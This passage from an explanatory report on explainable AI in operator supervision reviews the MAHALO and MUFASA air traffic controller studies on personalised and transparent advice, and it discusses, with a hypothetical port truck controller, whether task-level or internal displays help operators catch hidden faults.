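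The two studies explain how trust works in a control room but don't measure it. Neither compared air traffic controllers' confidence in a warning with how often such warnings were right. Controllers may also be more aware of false alarms than of missed conflicts, because a false alarm interrupts them, while a missing warning may go unnoticed if the aircraft pass safely. A learned controller can change with every round of training, so the port would have to check whether last month's advice about wet containers still applied.

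Most experiments on explanations leave out colleagues and procedures. Participants work alone for an hour with an unfamiliar system. An explanation might matter less at a port with good training and open discussion of errors, or more if operators used it to work out together why a truck had gone wrong.

### Advice in a controller's own style

The European project MAHALO tested whether air traffic controllers would be more willing to work with an AI system if it explained its advice, or if its advice resembled what they would have done. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the results. Of the 34 controllers who took part, they analysed data from 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

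Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, six versions each of six situations. Some weeks later, the same controllers supervised an agent that handled routine traffic and gave advice on how to resolve conflicts. The advice came in three kinds:

- personal advice, based on the controller's own earlier solutions
- group advice, from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions
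- optimised advice, from a program that learned to keep aircraft apart with short detours and used nobody's solutions

The display had three levels as well. The simplest showed the new heading as a line. The next added a diagram of which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. The most detailed also stated in words how far apart the aircraft would stay if the controller followed the advice. Every controller saw each combination twice, once in situation A and once in situation B.

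Controllers did not consistently prefer advice in their own style.

| | Italy, A | Italy, B | Sweden, A | Sweden, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance aimed for by optimised advice (nautical miles) | 6.6 | 7.7 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| Advice with the highest agreement | Optimised | No overall difference | Personal and optimised | Personal and group |

The controllers could also alter the advice before carrying it out. In situation A, Italian controllers changed the distance between the aircraft more after personal advice (an average of 1.62 nautical miles) than after optimised advice (0.54). Controllers in Sweden did the opposite, changing it by an average of 0.70 nautical miles after personal advice and 2.02 after optimised advice.

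The personal advice may not have closely matched how each controller worked. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each controller, so they constructed the advice by looking for patterns in six solutions each controller gave to the same situation. Most controllers weren't consistent even across those six. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Sweden it came later and kept aircraft much further apart.

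An earlier project, MUFASA, got a clearer result with a simpler method. It showed 16 controllers replays of their own solutions, disguised as a machine's advice. Controllers accepted these more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

The explanations in MAHALO had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, controllers responded slightly less favourably when they were shown more explanation. In situation B in Italy, agreement with group advice rose as the display showed more, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell (*p* = 0.011).

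Westin and colleagues think the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to see how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft, and to object if they preferred another distance. They divided controllers by how close their own habits came to the optimised advice. With the fullest display in situation B in Italy, half or more of the controllers with similar habits left the distance exactly as advised, while controllers whose habits differed more typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. These results are suggestive at best, because the groups had only seven or nine people and the researchers made many comparisons.

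The project's report to the European Commission, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* (CORDIS), sensibly concludes that a good explanation should lower acceptance of bad advice, so a fall in acceptance does not prove that an explanation has failed.

But MAHALO can't show that its explanations helped controllers reject bad advice, because the advice differed in style and none of it was deliberately wrong. A controller who changes 7.7 nautical miles to 6 is expressing a preference, since both distances are above the usual minimum of 5. The researchers measured acceptance, agreement, understanding and workload, among other things, but published no trust scores. The results come from two traffic situations, which each controller saw nine times.

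Cocchioni and colleagues, who drew up guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION, make stronger claims than the data support. They think highly personalized advice with little explanation is the most beneficial, and that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is effective. But operators who already knew a system was effective would have little need to calibrate their trust. The controllers seem to have been more cautious. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, they were open to using the system but less keen to act on its solutions without inspecting them.

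Personalized advice also carries a risk that would not show up in acceptance figures. Suppose the port trained a controller to steer like Tom. He would probably accept more of its commands, since they would look right to him. But if he tends to cut one corner too closely, the truck would do the same, and he would see nothing wrong when he needed a warning.

### Showing the task or showing the network

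The circles around relevant aircraft and MAHALO's diagram show distances, routes and other things that controllers already think about, whereas a layer display shows what happens inside the software. Cocchioni and colleagues doubt that controllers need to understand a neural network the way its developers do. They cite the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which similarly distinguishes explanations for a system's developers from explanations for its operators.

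The main advantage of a task-level display is that operators can check it against what they know. Controllers could tell that Hawk had misjudged TomJet because they know how long an aircraft takes to catch up at 12 knots. No port operator knows how much layer two should contribute to a left turn.

A task-level display can also reveal some dangers before anything goes wrong. Hawk and Falcon never let aircraft come too close, but instructors could see from the clearances alone that safety depended on further instructions. Mira's screen could similarly draw where the truck would go if it held its current command for another five seconds. If the line ended in a stack of containers, she would know that the truck needed a new command to avoid hitting them.

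The case for internal displays is stronger when a controller does the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose the truck has learned to follow a painted line on the quay and barely responds to the containers. While the line is there, every command is right and every planned path looks sensible, so Mira could watch for a year without seeing a fault. The truck could then fail when someone repaints the quay. The Amidar agents in Druce's study had a similar weakness.

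An engineer could discover that the truck depends on the line by covering the line in recorded pictures, or by looking for units that respond to paint. Mira would be much less likely to discover this from a live display, partly because hidden faults are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 rests on a bad reason, and an internal warning catches 90 per cent of these but also goes off for 2 per cent of sound commands. In 10,000 commands, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 200. Only one warning in 23 would be worth acting on, a far smaller share than with the conflict tool whose false alarms British controllers have had to learn to weed out. An engineer could work through all 209 cases in a few days, but Mira would have only a few seconds for each and would soon stop looking at them.

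The engineer's findings could still reach her in a form she can use. If the truck depends on the painted line, the port should retrain it and, until then, tell operators to take over wherever the paint has worn away. Operators would then understand the truck's weaknesses better without needing to know which layer was responsible.

Some problems can't wait for an engineer, such as a sudden storm unlike anything in the controller's training. For these, the port could use the measure Druce and colleagues displayed, of how far current conditions are from those in training, without showing it to Mira. Above a tested threshold, software would warn her that conditions are unfamiliar and that she should slow the truck down.

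Nobody seems to have tested whether working operators find hidden faults sooner with an internal display than with a task-level one. A good test would be to train a controller to depend on the painted line, let operators supervise the truck while the line is intact, and then ask them what the truck would do if the line disappeared. While supervising, one group would see the planned path, another the influence of each layer, and a third the camera picture with the most influential areas highlighted. The third group would probably predict best, since similar highlights exposed the faulty Breakout agent. From the layer scores, operators might learn that layer two mattered a great deal, but not that it was responding to paint.
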